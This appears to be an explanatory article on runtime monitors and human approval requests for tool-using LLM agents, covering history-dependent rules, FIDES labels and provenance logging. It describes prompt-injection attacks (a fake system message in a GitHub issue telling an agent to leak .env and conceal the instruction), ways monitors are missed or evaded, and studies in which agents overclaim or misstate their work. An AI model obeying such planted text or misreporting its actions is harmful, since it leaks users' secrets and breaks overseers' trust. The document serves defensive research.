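# Human approval requests triggered by rules about an AI agent's past steps

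## How a rule about past steps ends in a request to a person

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works through a task one action at a time, choosing each action based on the results so far. Most of these actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to other software to read a file, query a database, send an email or post a comment. The people who deploy agents put limits on these calls. Some limits apply to a single action, such as a ban on deleting files. Others, called history-dependent rules, forbid an action only because of what the agent did earlier. For example, an agent may be allowed to read private files and to post in public, but not to post in public after reading a private file. When an agent is about to break a history-dependent rule, the software around it can pause the task and send a person, called the approver, an approval request asking whether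 to go ahead.

To apply such a rule, the software needs a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps in a task, in order, with their inputs and results. The trace in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) includes the user's messages, the agent's messages, its tool calls and what those calls returned. It excludes the model's internal reasoning, which the paper's checking software does not read.

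The monitor is software that sits outside the agent and checks each proposed action against the rules before the action runs. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains why both conditions matter. An agent that can write and run code could in principle write code that bypasses checks inside its own program, and software that reads the logs afterwards can report a leak but cannot prevent one. The paper also points out that whoever builds the system decides what counts as a step. If an agent writes a script and the trace records the whole run as one step, a rule about reading files and then sending messages will not be triggered, even when the script does both.

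### Violations that one action does not reveal

Most rules in use depend on little besides the proposed action. Kekatos and colleagues give typical examples of rules that refuse a money transfer above some amount, allow only listed tools, or ask the user before any deletion. Cedar, a rule language from Amazon's cloud division AWS, gives the same request the same answer whatever came before it. AWS has since released an extension, Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier calls, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*.

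*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what these single-action rules miss. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. Instructions planted in one vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and propose sending it to the auditor. Taken alone, the proposed action has nothing wrong with it, since the user permits the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The problem is that the file was made from the raw invoice rows, and the user had said at the start that the auditor should receive only summary totals.

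Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a monitor can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier steps. A local violation is evident from the action and its arguments, as when the agent proposes to send money to a prohibited recipient. They tested their own monitor on 120 scripted violations, and it caught 38 of the 40 local ones and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. When they removed its running record of earlier events, it caught only 16 of the 80 cumulative ones. The scripts are variations on 24 templates, so the exact figures may not carry over to other agents, but the choice of cases is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

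Rules about earlier steps can cover more than a file's origin. One rule may allow a payment only if the payee's details came from a lookup in the trace, and another may allow a command to a physical device only if someone consented within the past 24 hours. To enforce these rules, a monitor must store data or times from earlier steps, while simpler rules need very little memory.

### A monitor with two states

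The computer scientist Fred Schneider described a minimal version in 2000, long before language-model agents. The problem then was code that a computer downloads and runs without fully trusting it. To keep such a program from leaking information, one might forbid it to send messages after it has read a file. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, expressed that rule as a security automaton, a machine with a few states and a set of permitted moves between them:

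```
     anything but a file read            anything but a send
              +------+                         +-----+
              |      v                         |     v
start --> [ no file read ] -- file read --> [ file read ]
```

The monitor runs this machine alongside the program and treats each step the program is about to take as an event. If an arrow from the current state matches the event, the monitor allows the step and the machine follows the arrow. A program that has read no files can send any number of messages, because a send matches the "anything but a file read" arrow, which loops back to the same state. The first file read moves the machine to the right-hand state, which it never leaves. No arrow from that state matches a send, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send a message.

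In the general form, the automaton has a set of states, some of them starting states, and a transition function δ(q, e) that gives the states reachable from state q on event e. The monitor keeps the set of states the automaton could be in. At each event, it replaces that set with every state that δ allows from any state in the set, and it rejects the event if the new set is empty.

Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and that the diagram's rule holds only if the event "send" covers them all. An agent can, for example, send the secret in an email, in a comment, or inside a web address it requests.

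Any monitor of this type is also limited in what it can enforce, because it has only the steps so far and must reject a bad run at some definite step. Basin et al. (2012) restate the result as two conditions: the sequence of actions must be enough to determine whether a run complies, and a run that complies must also have complied at every earlier step. Access rules based on history meet both conditions, but a ban on information flow does not. Whether a message carries information from a file depends on whether the message would have been different had the file been different, and that can't be determined from the record of a single run. A monitor meant to prevent leaks therefore enforces a stricter rule, such as "no send after a file read", which also stops messages that would have leaked nothing.

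A major reason to bring in a person is that someone who reads the message can often tell whether it contains anything from the file. A monitor can instead halt the program, as Schneider's does, drop the forbidden action and let the program continue, as some of the monitors in *More Enforceable Security Policies* do, or rewrite the action into an acceptable one. With an approval request, the action can still go ahead unchanged if the person finds it acceptable.

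### Scoring a proposed action against the trace

Kaptein and colleagues give the same idea a more general form, meant for an organisation that runs many agents. Each rule becomes a function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity and whatever the organisation has registered about it, such as its purpose and risk class. P is the partial path, meaning the trace so far. The proposed action, s, consists of a type and an input but has no result, since it has not run yet. Σ is a state that all the organisation's agents share. The function's output is the probability that running s would violate the rule. The function must be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce that probability.

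Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only A and the type of s. It returns 0 if the agent may take that type of action and 1 if not. Most history-dependent rules need the trace, P, and a few also need Σ. For example, Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank whose advisory and trading sides must not share information about pending deals, with an agent on each side. If the advisory agent reads deal data and then delegates a task to the trading agent, neither has exceeded its own permissions, and the breach appears only in a record that covers both agents.

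With several rules in force, the monitor combines their scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Two rules that score an action at 0.5 and 0.2 give a combined score, v, of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.6. The organisation sets thresholds on v. Below one threshold the action runs, above another the monitor ends the task, and in between it can add a hint to the agent's instructions, alert someone or request approval. The formula makes this look more exact than it is. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. In the product its authors are developing, the scores represent how serious a concern is, because the data needed to turn them into real probabilities do not yet exist. Many of the rules they list return only 0 or 1, and with those the formula reduces to requesting approval if any rule fires.

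They treat a person's answer as another step in the trace that later rules can test for, rather than as a final safeguard outside the system. One of their sample rules returns 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and the trace contains no human approval, and 0 once the trace contains one. Kekatos and colleagues show the same mechanism on recorded attacks. In one recording, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named confirm_for_deletion and then deletes. Their rule that every destructive action needs an earlier approval does not fire, because their software counts the call to that tool as an approval. In another recording, the agent exports data without any earlier approval, and the matching rule for exports fires.

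Taken literally, though, the sample rule from Kaptein and colleagues is satisfied by any approval. If a person approves one harmless email early in the task, the rule permits every external action after it. A working version has to limit what each approval covers.

### A GitHub issue, a private file and a public comment

FIDES combines these pieces in software that anyone can install. Microsoft added this security layer to Agent Framework, its software for building agents, in May 2026. FIDES is middleware, so it sits between the agent and its tools and handles every call between them. Microsoft released it as an experimental feature and in November was still changing how it ties approvals to stored calls, according to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

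In Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Eduard van Valkenburg and Shruti Tople describe an attack on an AI agent that looks after a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and anyone can report a problem with a public project by opening an "issue". The agent reads issues, sorts them and posts replies, and it can also read and write the project's files. An attacker opens an issue that looks like a routine report of a failed build on macOS, but ends it with a fake system message. The message claims that the user has already authorised access to the project's secrets, and it tells the agent to read a file named .env, post the contents as a reply and not mention the instruction. Files with that name commonly hold passwords and access keys. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent will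 read in the hope that the model takes it for an instruction.

FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of content. One records integrity, trusted or untrusted. The other records confidentiality, which is public, private or, for the most sensitive personal data, user_identity. The monitor also maintains a label for the agent's whole context, everything the model has read so far in the run, and the most restrictive label on any item becomes the label of the whole. Suppose that the model falls for the trick:

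| Proposed tool call | Limit on that tool | Outcome | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | | | trusted, public |
| Read the issue | none that applies | runs | untrusted, public |
| Read .env | none that applies | runs | untrusted, private |
| Post the contents as a public comment | context must be public | violation | untrusted, private |

The issue is labeled untrusted and public, since a stranger wrote it in a public place. The file is labeled trusted and private. Neither call breaks a rule, but after the second the context is both untrusted and private. The comment tool's developer has set its max_allowed_confidentiality limit to "public". The context now exceeds that limit, so the monitor stops the comment before it appears. The confidentiality check follows Schneider's diagram, with "private" in place of "file read".

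The setting approval_on_violation determines what happens next. It is off by default, so the monitor blocks the call and returns an error. When it is on, as in the example, the monitor instead sends the user an approval request that includes the tool's name and the label that caused the violation, and the user can reject the call or allow it. Microsoft suggests blocking calls outright in production systems in low-trust environments, and requesting approval in interactive use, development and testing.

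The "private" label caused the block. The "untrusted" label had no effect because the comment tool has no integrity limit. It would have mattered if the planted text had told the agent to overwrite a file, since an untrusted context blocks the file-writing tool. So a request that names only the comment tool and the "private" label omits what the approver would most want to know, which is that a stranger's text set off the whole sequence. Microsoft lists the coarseness of these requests among the current limitations of FIDES.

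The rule also fires more often than stopping the attack requires. If a maintainer asks the agent to read a private file and then thank someone in a public comment, the comment triggers a request because the context is private, even though there is no attacker and the comment contains nothing from the file. Schneider's analysis predicts this overreach. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a narrower rule for a similar attack, which moves data from a private GitHub project to a public one. This rule stops a public post only when the context is both untrusted and private, so an agent that works only on private projects, or only on public ones, finishes without interruption. However, the narrower rule does not stop an agent that reads only trusted private material from posting some of it in public by mistake.

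Someone must decide in advance what the request about the .env file shows the maintainer: the text of the comment, the file it came from, the issue that started the task, or just a tool name and a label. Approval may permit only this comment, every later comment in the task, or any later use of the file's contents. The task stops until someone answers, so the system needs a limit on how long it waits and a rule for what to do if nobody replies. The maintainer may also answer without reading the comment, which becomes more likely as requests pile up and approval fatigue, the decline in attention from answering many of them, sets in.

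## Recording the agent's steps and the origin of its data

When the GitHub agent proposes its public comment, the evidence against posting it is in the agent's earlier steps. The monitor can't find out afterwards which file the agent read, or whose text it read before that, so it must record this information as the agent reads. Everything in an approval request about the agent's past steps comes from this record.

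### What the monitor has to store

For every step, Hossain and colleagues store the operation, its actual arguments, the resources involved, the effects that the monitor observed, and references to the data that went into it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a longer list of eight fields, meant to let investigators reconstruct an incident. For the comment in the GitHub attack, the fields would hold roughly this:

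| Field | Content for the public comment |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | the comment tool and the full text of the comment |
| Rule verdict | the rule that fired, its version and its outcome |
| Human approval | who answered, when, and the request they saw |
| Execution | the call as the software sent it, with exact parameters |
| Effects | what the tool returned and what changed, or an error |
| Origin of the context | the issue and the .env file, with fingerprints of their contents |
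| Origin of the code | the versions of the agent and its tools |
| Delegation | the agent that asked for this step, if another one did |

A log can mention every step an agent took and still lack the information needed to check a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on some field, and none of the relevant steps in the log has that field, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, a rule might forbid sending customer data outside the company unless another tool has cleaned it first. If the log does not store what kind of data each step returned, nobody can use it to check compliance with that rule, however long the log is. Log designers therefore need to start from the rules when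 deciding which fields to record.

A tool call's arguments and effects need separate entries because the tool can do more than the call requests. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) distinguishes the effects a call requests from those it produces. A monitor that checks only the requested effects is safe only if the call never produces any others, and an update to the tool can break this condition without changing the call.

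Some effects never reach the log. The monitor in *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) logs an effect only when the tool reports success. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, the log contains no payment, and a rule against paying twice will let the agent pay again. To prevent this, the system has to check the outcome with the payment service or attach a unique key to each payment so that the service can recognise a duplicate.

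### Why the agent cannot keep the record

In the GitHub attack, the attacker uses the planted text to tell the agent not to mention the instruction. An agent that obeys the rest of the text will probably obey that part too and leave the instruction out of any account it gives.

Agents also misreport their work when nobody is attacking them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on tasks that required reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the recorded tool calls. A file counted as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. The models included Claude Fable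 5 and GPT-5.6, so the problem was not limited to small or old systems. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, found 679 cases, or 10.3%, in which an agent misstated what it did.

Even an accurate report leaves out most of the trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 coding sessions by real developers and found that the agent's closing message referred to about one action in eleven. That is reasonable for a summary, but the omitted actions may well include the one that makes a later action forbidden. They also had a language model check some of the reports' claims against the logs, but it was too lenient to rely on, accepting 37 of the 63 claims that a human coder judged unsupported.

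The logs in these comparisons come from the software around the agent, which records each call as the agent makes it. A monitor can also record calls with little extra work, because every call already passes through it. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking a call before it runs and writing a protected record of it, which is short compared with the time a model usually takes to choose an action.

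The log needs protection because an agent or attacker with access to it could rewrite it. In the recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, which is a short fingerprint computed from that entry's contents. Editing, deleting or reordering old entries breaks the chain of hashes, and their full system detected all such changes in tests on synthetic workloads. The chain can't reveal steps that never reached the recorder. An attacker who takes over the machine can also write false entries from then on.

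### Following data from one step to the next

The monitor in *Kairos* (2026) sits outside the agent and observes only what crosses the agent's boundary, such as an incoming file or an outgoing network request. In the GitHub attack, such a monitor can record the contents of .env going in and a comment coming out, but not what the model did in between. The cautious assumption is therefore that everything that went in may have affected what came out.

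Hossain and colleagues apply this assumption to files. Their monitor keeps an ancestry for each file, meaning the set of sources it descends from. When the agent writes a new file z′ from the inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

ancestry(z′) ⊇ ancestry(z₁) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(zₖ)

In the invoice attack, the agent reads the invoices and the monitor records them as a source. When the agent copies raw rows into report.csv, the monitor records the invoices as a source of that file. This record would carry over if the agent renamed the file or pasted its contents into a second one. When the agent proposes to email report.csv, the monitor looks up the file's sources and describes the effect as sending the auditor a file made from raw invoice rows. It then compares that effect with the user's restriction to summary totals.

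Ancestry alone isn't enough in this case, because a file containing only totals also descends from the raw rows, and the user wanted the auditor to have that file. The monitor must also store which operation produced each file to distinguish a sum from a copy.

Many monitors use labels, which are more compact than a list of ancestors. When an agent makes something from several inputs, the monitor gives the result the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. The join of trusted and untrusted is untrusted, and the join of public and private is private. Labels can also list people. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use the set of people who may read a piece of data, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper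 that introduced FIDES, add the set of people who may have written it:

| | Document x | Document y | Anything made from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read it | A, B, C | B, C, D | B, C |
| Who may have written it | A, B, C | B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

Suppose the agent summarizes documents x and y. A is not allowed to read y, and D is not allowed to read x. Since the summary could contain text from either document, only B and C may read it, so the join of the two reader sets is their intersection. If the agent proposes to email the summary to A, the monitor reports a violation, even if every sentence in the summary comes from x. For writers, the join is the union, because anyone who could have written to either document could have influenced the summary.

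In the simplest agent that Costa and colleagues describe, labels travel through a run like this:

1. The user's message starts the conversation history, normally with the label "trusted, public".
2. The model reads the history and proposes a tool call. The call and its arguments take the label of the history.
3. The monitor compares those labels with the limits on the tool. If they fit, the call runs.
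4. The result takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read.
5. The monitor adds the result to the history and joins its label to the history's label. The model then proposes the next call.

The check in step 3 can miss a tool that reads and sends data in one call. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it out. The history still has a permissive label when the agent proposes the call, and the label changes only after the email has been sent. Their monitor therefore uses what the tool's developer has declared about the data it reads to compute the label the call would produce, and checks that label before the tool runs. Tools don't always return what their developers declared, so the monitor also checks the actual result before the model sees it.

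Labels mainly track data that passes from one place to another. They are weaker when private data affects only the agent's choice of action. For example, if an agent contacts a lawyer because a file mentions a lawsuit, anyone who sees the message can guess something about the file, even if the message quotes none of it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent reads private data. Approvers receive no requests about flows that the labels miss. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases in which data influenced an action only through the agent's choices, and 25 of 30 in which data crossed from one session or agent to another.

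### How labels accumulate

In the same tests, FIDES also raised an alarm in 94 of 140 harmless cases in which the source data did not reach the action, because it treats every input as affecting every output. A join can never make a label less restrictive, so restrictions build up over a task, a problem known as label creep. If the agent that summarised x and y then reads a third document, open only to D and E, the set of permitted readers becomes empty. From then on, the monitor will flag any email the agent tries to send, even one that contains nothing from the documents.

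Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how label creep depends on the way a group of agents is organised. They used a simulator with no language model in it. Each simulated task was a set of tool calls, mostly 20, some of which needed the results of others, and the simulator divided the calls among five or more agents. A few calls introduced sensitive data. Any agent that received sensitive data kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task, including an agent that merely passed the data along. Gregory and colleagues then computed the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it:

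loss = sensitive calls / all calls

If a single agent makes 20 calls and the fifth reads something sensitive, the loss is 80%, because that call and the 15 after it count.

To separate the effect of the layout from that of the task, they compared each layout with an ideal one that directly links only the agents that need each other's results. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, routing everything through a central coordinator added about 5 percentage points to the loss, a hierarchy of managers about 4, and a ring about 3. Linking every agent to every other one added nothing. Across nine layouts, the loss fell as the share of possible links in use rose (rank correlation −0.96). Splitting the work among more agents also reduced the loss, since each agent saw less, but in densely linked layouts the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents.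 Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped in every layout.

Even the ideal layout had substantial losses, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't prevent label creep. But the figures don't directly measure approval requests. A sensitive label can trigger a request only when the agent calls a tool whose limit the label exceeds, whereas the simulator counts every call made under the label, including calls that no rule would stop.

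Keeping restrictive data out of the model's context can limit creep. When a tool returns an untrusted email, FIDES can store the email in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can then request that the email be sent to a colleague without reading it, so an instruction planted in the email can't influence the decision to send. This doesn't work when the next step depends on what the email says. FIDES can then have a separate model without tools read the email and return an answer in a fixed form. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a rule may allow that much influence from an untrusted source.

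Kravchenko and colleagues similarly use a temporary copy of the agent, which reads the risky material and returns only values of a fixed type, such as a ticket number and a severity level. On a set of 20 simulated office workflows, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna completed 87% to 89% of runs with their full system and 56.5% without the temporary copies. A copy that is misled by planted text can still return a false value of the permitted type, so whoever sets up the system has to decide whether to trust the answer. A person can also clear a piece of data by declaring it trusted, which is called endorsement.

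The other approach is to drop unnecessary labels. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied programs that insert several pieces of data into a prompt, and found that 12–14% of those pieces never affected the model's output. Their tool estimates which inputs a model used from its attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the text contributes. On recorded attacks against an agent, the tool removed half of the unnecessary labels and wrongly removed 3.9% of the necessary ones. A rule against risky actions under an untrusted label still stopped all 34 attack calls. But Xu and colleagues also prove that an input with very low attention can determine the output, so the tool can guarantee only a low average rate of misses. That guarantee assumes that new cases resemble those used to calibrate the tool, and an attacker who writes the input has a reason to make it unusual.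 For approval requests, a missing label is much worse than an unnecessary one, because it can let a harmful action run without a request rather than just waste some of the approver's time.

Creep also depends on how much data each label covers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this unit as hard to choose for language models. Older systems could label a variable or a file, but a model takes in its whole context as one stream that mixes many sources. A web agent could, for example, label each passage by the site it came from. Finer labels help only if the monitor can also identify which passages shaped the output, the problem Xu and colleagues try to solve.

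### Full trace or short summary

A monitor can keep a running summary of the trace instead of rereading it all at every step. Joining labels one at a time gives the same result as joining them all at once, so the monitor can keep a single label for all the data the agent has read. Kaptein and colleagues propose keeping a few running values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, whether anyone has given approval, and the number of steps. Updating these values takes the same short time at step 1,000 as at step 10. For all the rules they list, the values give the same verdict as the full trace.

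*Agents as Software* (2026) gives an example of how little information a monitor may need. Two steps into an agent's handling of a refund, the monitor's state records that the user has logged in, that order 4821 exists, and that the customer has not yet shipped the item back. It also contains one open obligation, to verify that the item has arrived before issuing a refund. When the agent proposes the refund, the monitor compares the required status, "received", with the stored one, "not_shipped", and blocks the call.

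An approver usually needs more detail than the state records. In the GitHub attack, the state amounts to "untrusted, private", which is enough to stop the comment but does not identify the file or the issue that started the attack. Nian and colleagues describe another case, in which a rule blocks an agent's email and the agent changes the content and tries again. If the summary stores only the current proposal, the second attempt looks like an ordinary email. An approver who knows about the first attempt can ask whether the agent fixed the problem or found a way around the rule.

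The practical approach is to store both the agent's steps and the origin of its data, and to link them. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built stores each verdict with the identifiers of the events it depends on and the relevant parts of the user's instructions, so the approval request can draw on only those events. The links only work if the trace has a fixed structure. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for rule decisions in their structured record, every result was relevant, compared with 1.3% of the results from a text search.

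A full trace is also a security risk, since the trace of the GitHub attack would contain the passwords from .env. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event under its own key, so an operator can show an investigator selected events without revealing the rest. A system that builds approval requests from the trace would need a similar way to show an approver only the relevant events.

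### What each part of the record contributes

Hossain and colleagues also used their 120 scripted violations, along with 120 matching harmless cases, to test how much their monitor depends on each kind of evidence. They had used none of the underlying templates to develop the monitor. The full monitor returned "unknown" for six of the violations because evidence was missing, and these count as misses in its totals.

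They then removed parts of the monitor one at a time, and also tried attacks adapted to it and a record with gaps. The last column counts runs in which an agent carried out something the user had forbidden, with the monitor blocking every action it flagged or could not judge:

| Condition | Cumulative violations caught | False alerts | Unsafe effects executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 69 of 80 | 5 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
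| No ancestry links between files | 48 of 80 | 6 of 120 | 18 of 120 |
| No cumulative state | 16 of 80 | 3 of 120 | 31 of 120 |
| No check against the user's policy | 30 of 80 | 15 of 120 | 27 of 120 |
| Attacks adapted to the monitor | 60 of 80 | 5 of 120 | 12 of 120 |
| Incomplete record of events | 51 of 80 | 8 of 120 | 8 of 120 |

Without ancestry links, the monitor still has a record of earlier events but not of which file came from which, and it misses 21 more cumulative violations. Removing the user's policy leaves the monitor able to warn only about actions that look sensitive in general, so it misses most cumulative violations and produces three times as many false alerts. The original restriction, "summary totals only", therefore belongs in the record along with the agent's steps.

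The table's figures for unsafe effects come from live runs with one agent, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Hossain and colleagues also ran this agent and a second one, based on Qwen3-8B, with and without the gate that blocks actions the monitor flags or cannot judge. With the gate off, every action went ahead, and the Llama agent executed unsafe effects in 52 of 120 attacked runs and the Qwen agent in 58. With the gate on, these numbers fell to 6 and 7. The gate also reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed, from 104 to 100 out of 120 for the Llama agent and from 110 to 106 out of 120 for the Qwen agent. No person took part in these runs, because the gate blocked the actions it would otherwise have referred to someone.

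Both models are small and well behind current ones, and neither agent could take more than 15 actions. A stronger agent might resist more of the attacks, but it could also work for hundreds of steps and write its own code, which would make the ancestry of its data much harder to trace. The detection results come from scripted cases, so they are better evidence of which parts of the monitor matter than of how often it would succeed in an office.

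The run with an incomplete record is probably closest to ordinary conditions, since many tools don't report everything they do. The monitor caught only 51 of 80 cumulative violations, but unsafe effects rose only from 6 to 8 because the gate also blocked actions that the monitor could not evaluate. This extra blocking also lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks to 76.7%, compared with 83.3% for the Llama agent with a complete record.

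## Deciding which violations go to a person, and to whom

A gate that blocks every action the monitor flags or cannot evaluate needs no human approver, but it also stops legitimate work. Sending all of those actions to a person would let some of that work continue, but it would create many more requests. Most systems therefore refuse some of these actions, ask a person about others, and allow the rest.

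Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for developers, gives examples of actions that are always allowed, never allowed, or sent to a person for approval. The agent can search documents freely, but money transfers and emails wait for a person because they are neither always safe nor always dangerous. The system blocks database deletion without sending a request, because no answer would make the deletion acceptable. The tutorial's policy file marks transfers and emails as "deny" and adds a message containing the words "requires human approval", which the surrounding code searches for. This is fragile because rewording the message can silently turn the approval request into a refusal.

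### A procedure for sorting

The tutorial sorts by tool name, which is too crude for history-dependent rules. Four other things matter: whether anyone can undo the action, how much harm it could do, how certain the monitor is, and whether a person knows something the monitor does not. When a rule fires, the system can apply them in this order:

1. Refuse if the organisation would never permit the effect, whoever asked for it.
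2. Allow and log the action if someone can cheaply undo it and little harm can happen in the meantime.
3. If the monitor lacks a fact that it can look up, look it up and apply the rule again.
4. If the agent has an acceptable alternative, refuse, give the reason and let it try again.
5. Ask if a person with authority over the matter knows or can see something relevant that the monitor cannot.
6. Refuse everything else.

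Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a language model reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside service. Users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Anthropic graded past sessions for harm and reversibility on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Leaks generally belong near the top, because deleting a public comment that contains leaked information doesn't help once someone has copied it. Few actions that break a rule against leaks will therefore be let through as reversible.

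A policy can avoid many approval requests by looking up missing facts. Microsoft gives an example policy for an agent that posts in Teams, its workplace chat software. The policy allows a message if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. Otherwise, it fetches the channel's member list and compares it with the list of people who may read the content. The message goes out if every member may read it; if not, the policy returns "ask" with the IDs of the people who would gain access.

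A request is worth sending only if the person can add something. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to delete all the .tmp files in a project. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works, which the user may never have written down. No model, however capable, can supply information that is missing from its input. But an approver who sees only a tool name and a label has less information than the monitor, so asking them only adds delay.

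In the GitHub attack, the public comment could do serious, irreversible harm. The monitor can compare it with the contents of .env and block the comment if it contains a password from that file. If there is no match, the comment could still contain an encoded or paraphrased copy of a password, so this is a good case for asking the maintainer to approve it.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against letting a language model decide which actions need human review if the model has processed the same untrusted content as the agent, since an attacker could use that content to get a dangerous action rated as low-risk. AWS recommends fixed rules that combine the type of action and the resource with signals such as the time of day, the frequency of requests and recent anomalies. A model can also rate the risk, but the fixed rules have to check its rating.

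### Allowed, violation or unknown

Certainty needs its own place in the monitor's output. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built returns one of three verdicts on a proposed action:

- unknown, if the record lacks evidence needed to judge the action
- violation, if the action's projected effect breaks the user's policy
- allowed, otherwise

If a monitor has only two verdicts, safe and violation, it must choose one even when evidence is missing. Choosing safe lets harmful actions through, while choosing violation hides from the approver that evidence was missing. Hossain and colleagues' gate blocked these unknown cases, but they suggest that a deployed system could instead send them to a person and state what evidence is missing.

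Their scripted cases show what that would mean for the number of requests:

| | Allowed | Violation | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 actions that broke the policy | 7 | 107 | 6 |
| 120 harmless actions | 113 | 5 | 2 |

If only unknowns go to a person, the approver gets eight requests, and the monitor refuses five harmless actions. If violations go to a person as well, the approver gets 120 requests. The approver could then allow the five harmless actions, but could also mistakenly allow any of the 107 real violations. On these figures, sending only the unknowns is clearly better.

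However, half of the test cases were violations, and in ordinary use the share will be far smaller. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions break the policy and the monitor's error rates stay the same. The monitor will then flag about 50 actions, and refusing them all automatically would block about 41 harmless ones. Asking a person becomes much more attractive, unless the agent can easily finish its task another way. An organisation therefore needs to estimate how many of its alerts are real before it decides to refuse them all without asking.

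Some monitors divide uncertainty further. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. Several checks each return a verdict, and a definite violation overrides any other. This avoids a problem with the three-valued scheme, which, read literally, tests for missing evidence first and so can return "unknown" even when the available evidence already shows that an action is forbidden. With four verdicts, a system could refuse definite violations and ask a person only about presumed ones.

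### Counting how often a system has to ask

Tests of monitors often treat a request as a failure. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) scores a monitor that can block, allow or ask for clarification. Asking counts as a miss if the action was a violation, because the monitor did not stop it by itself, and as a false alarm if the action was safe. This scoring is reasonable for a monitor that works alone, but it is a poor measure of how well the monitor and a person would work together.

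Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures that count the requests directly. HITL stands for "human in the loop", and v(τᵢ) is the number of tool calls in the trace of task i that the monitor could not find compliant with the rules. Each such call would require one request. For n tasks:

HITL load = sum of v(τᵢ) over the tasks the agent completed

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

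TCR stands for task completion rate, so TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without asking anyone. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks:

| Task | Completed | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0 |
| B | yes | 1 |
| C | yes | 3 |
| D | no | 5 |

The HITL load is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. TCR@0 is 25%, because only task A needed no requests. TCR@1 and TCR@2 are both 50%, and TCR@3 is 75%. TCR stays at 75% with further requests because the agent never completes task D.

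The five requests in task D do not count towards the load, although a real approver would have had to handle at least some of them. Kolluri and colleagues leave out failed tasks because a person would probably notice that the agent was making no progress and stop it. They also assume the person approves every request in a completed task. The load is therefore a fair way to compare agents on harmless tasks, but it underestimates the approver's work and does not measure the quality of the approver's answers.

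### Agents that plan around the rules

Kolluri and colleagues used these measures to test Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES. Under ordinary FIDES, the model that plans the task doesn't have access to the rules, so it may read an untrusted email early on that causes every later action to be restricted. Prudentia's tool descriptions state which tools have significant effects, which send data out and which are always allowed. The agent also has access to the current label of its context, so it can predict which calls will require human approval.

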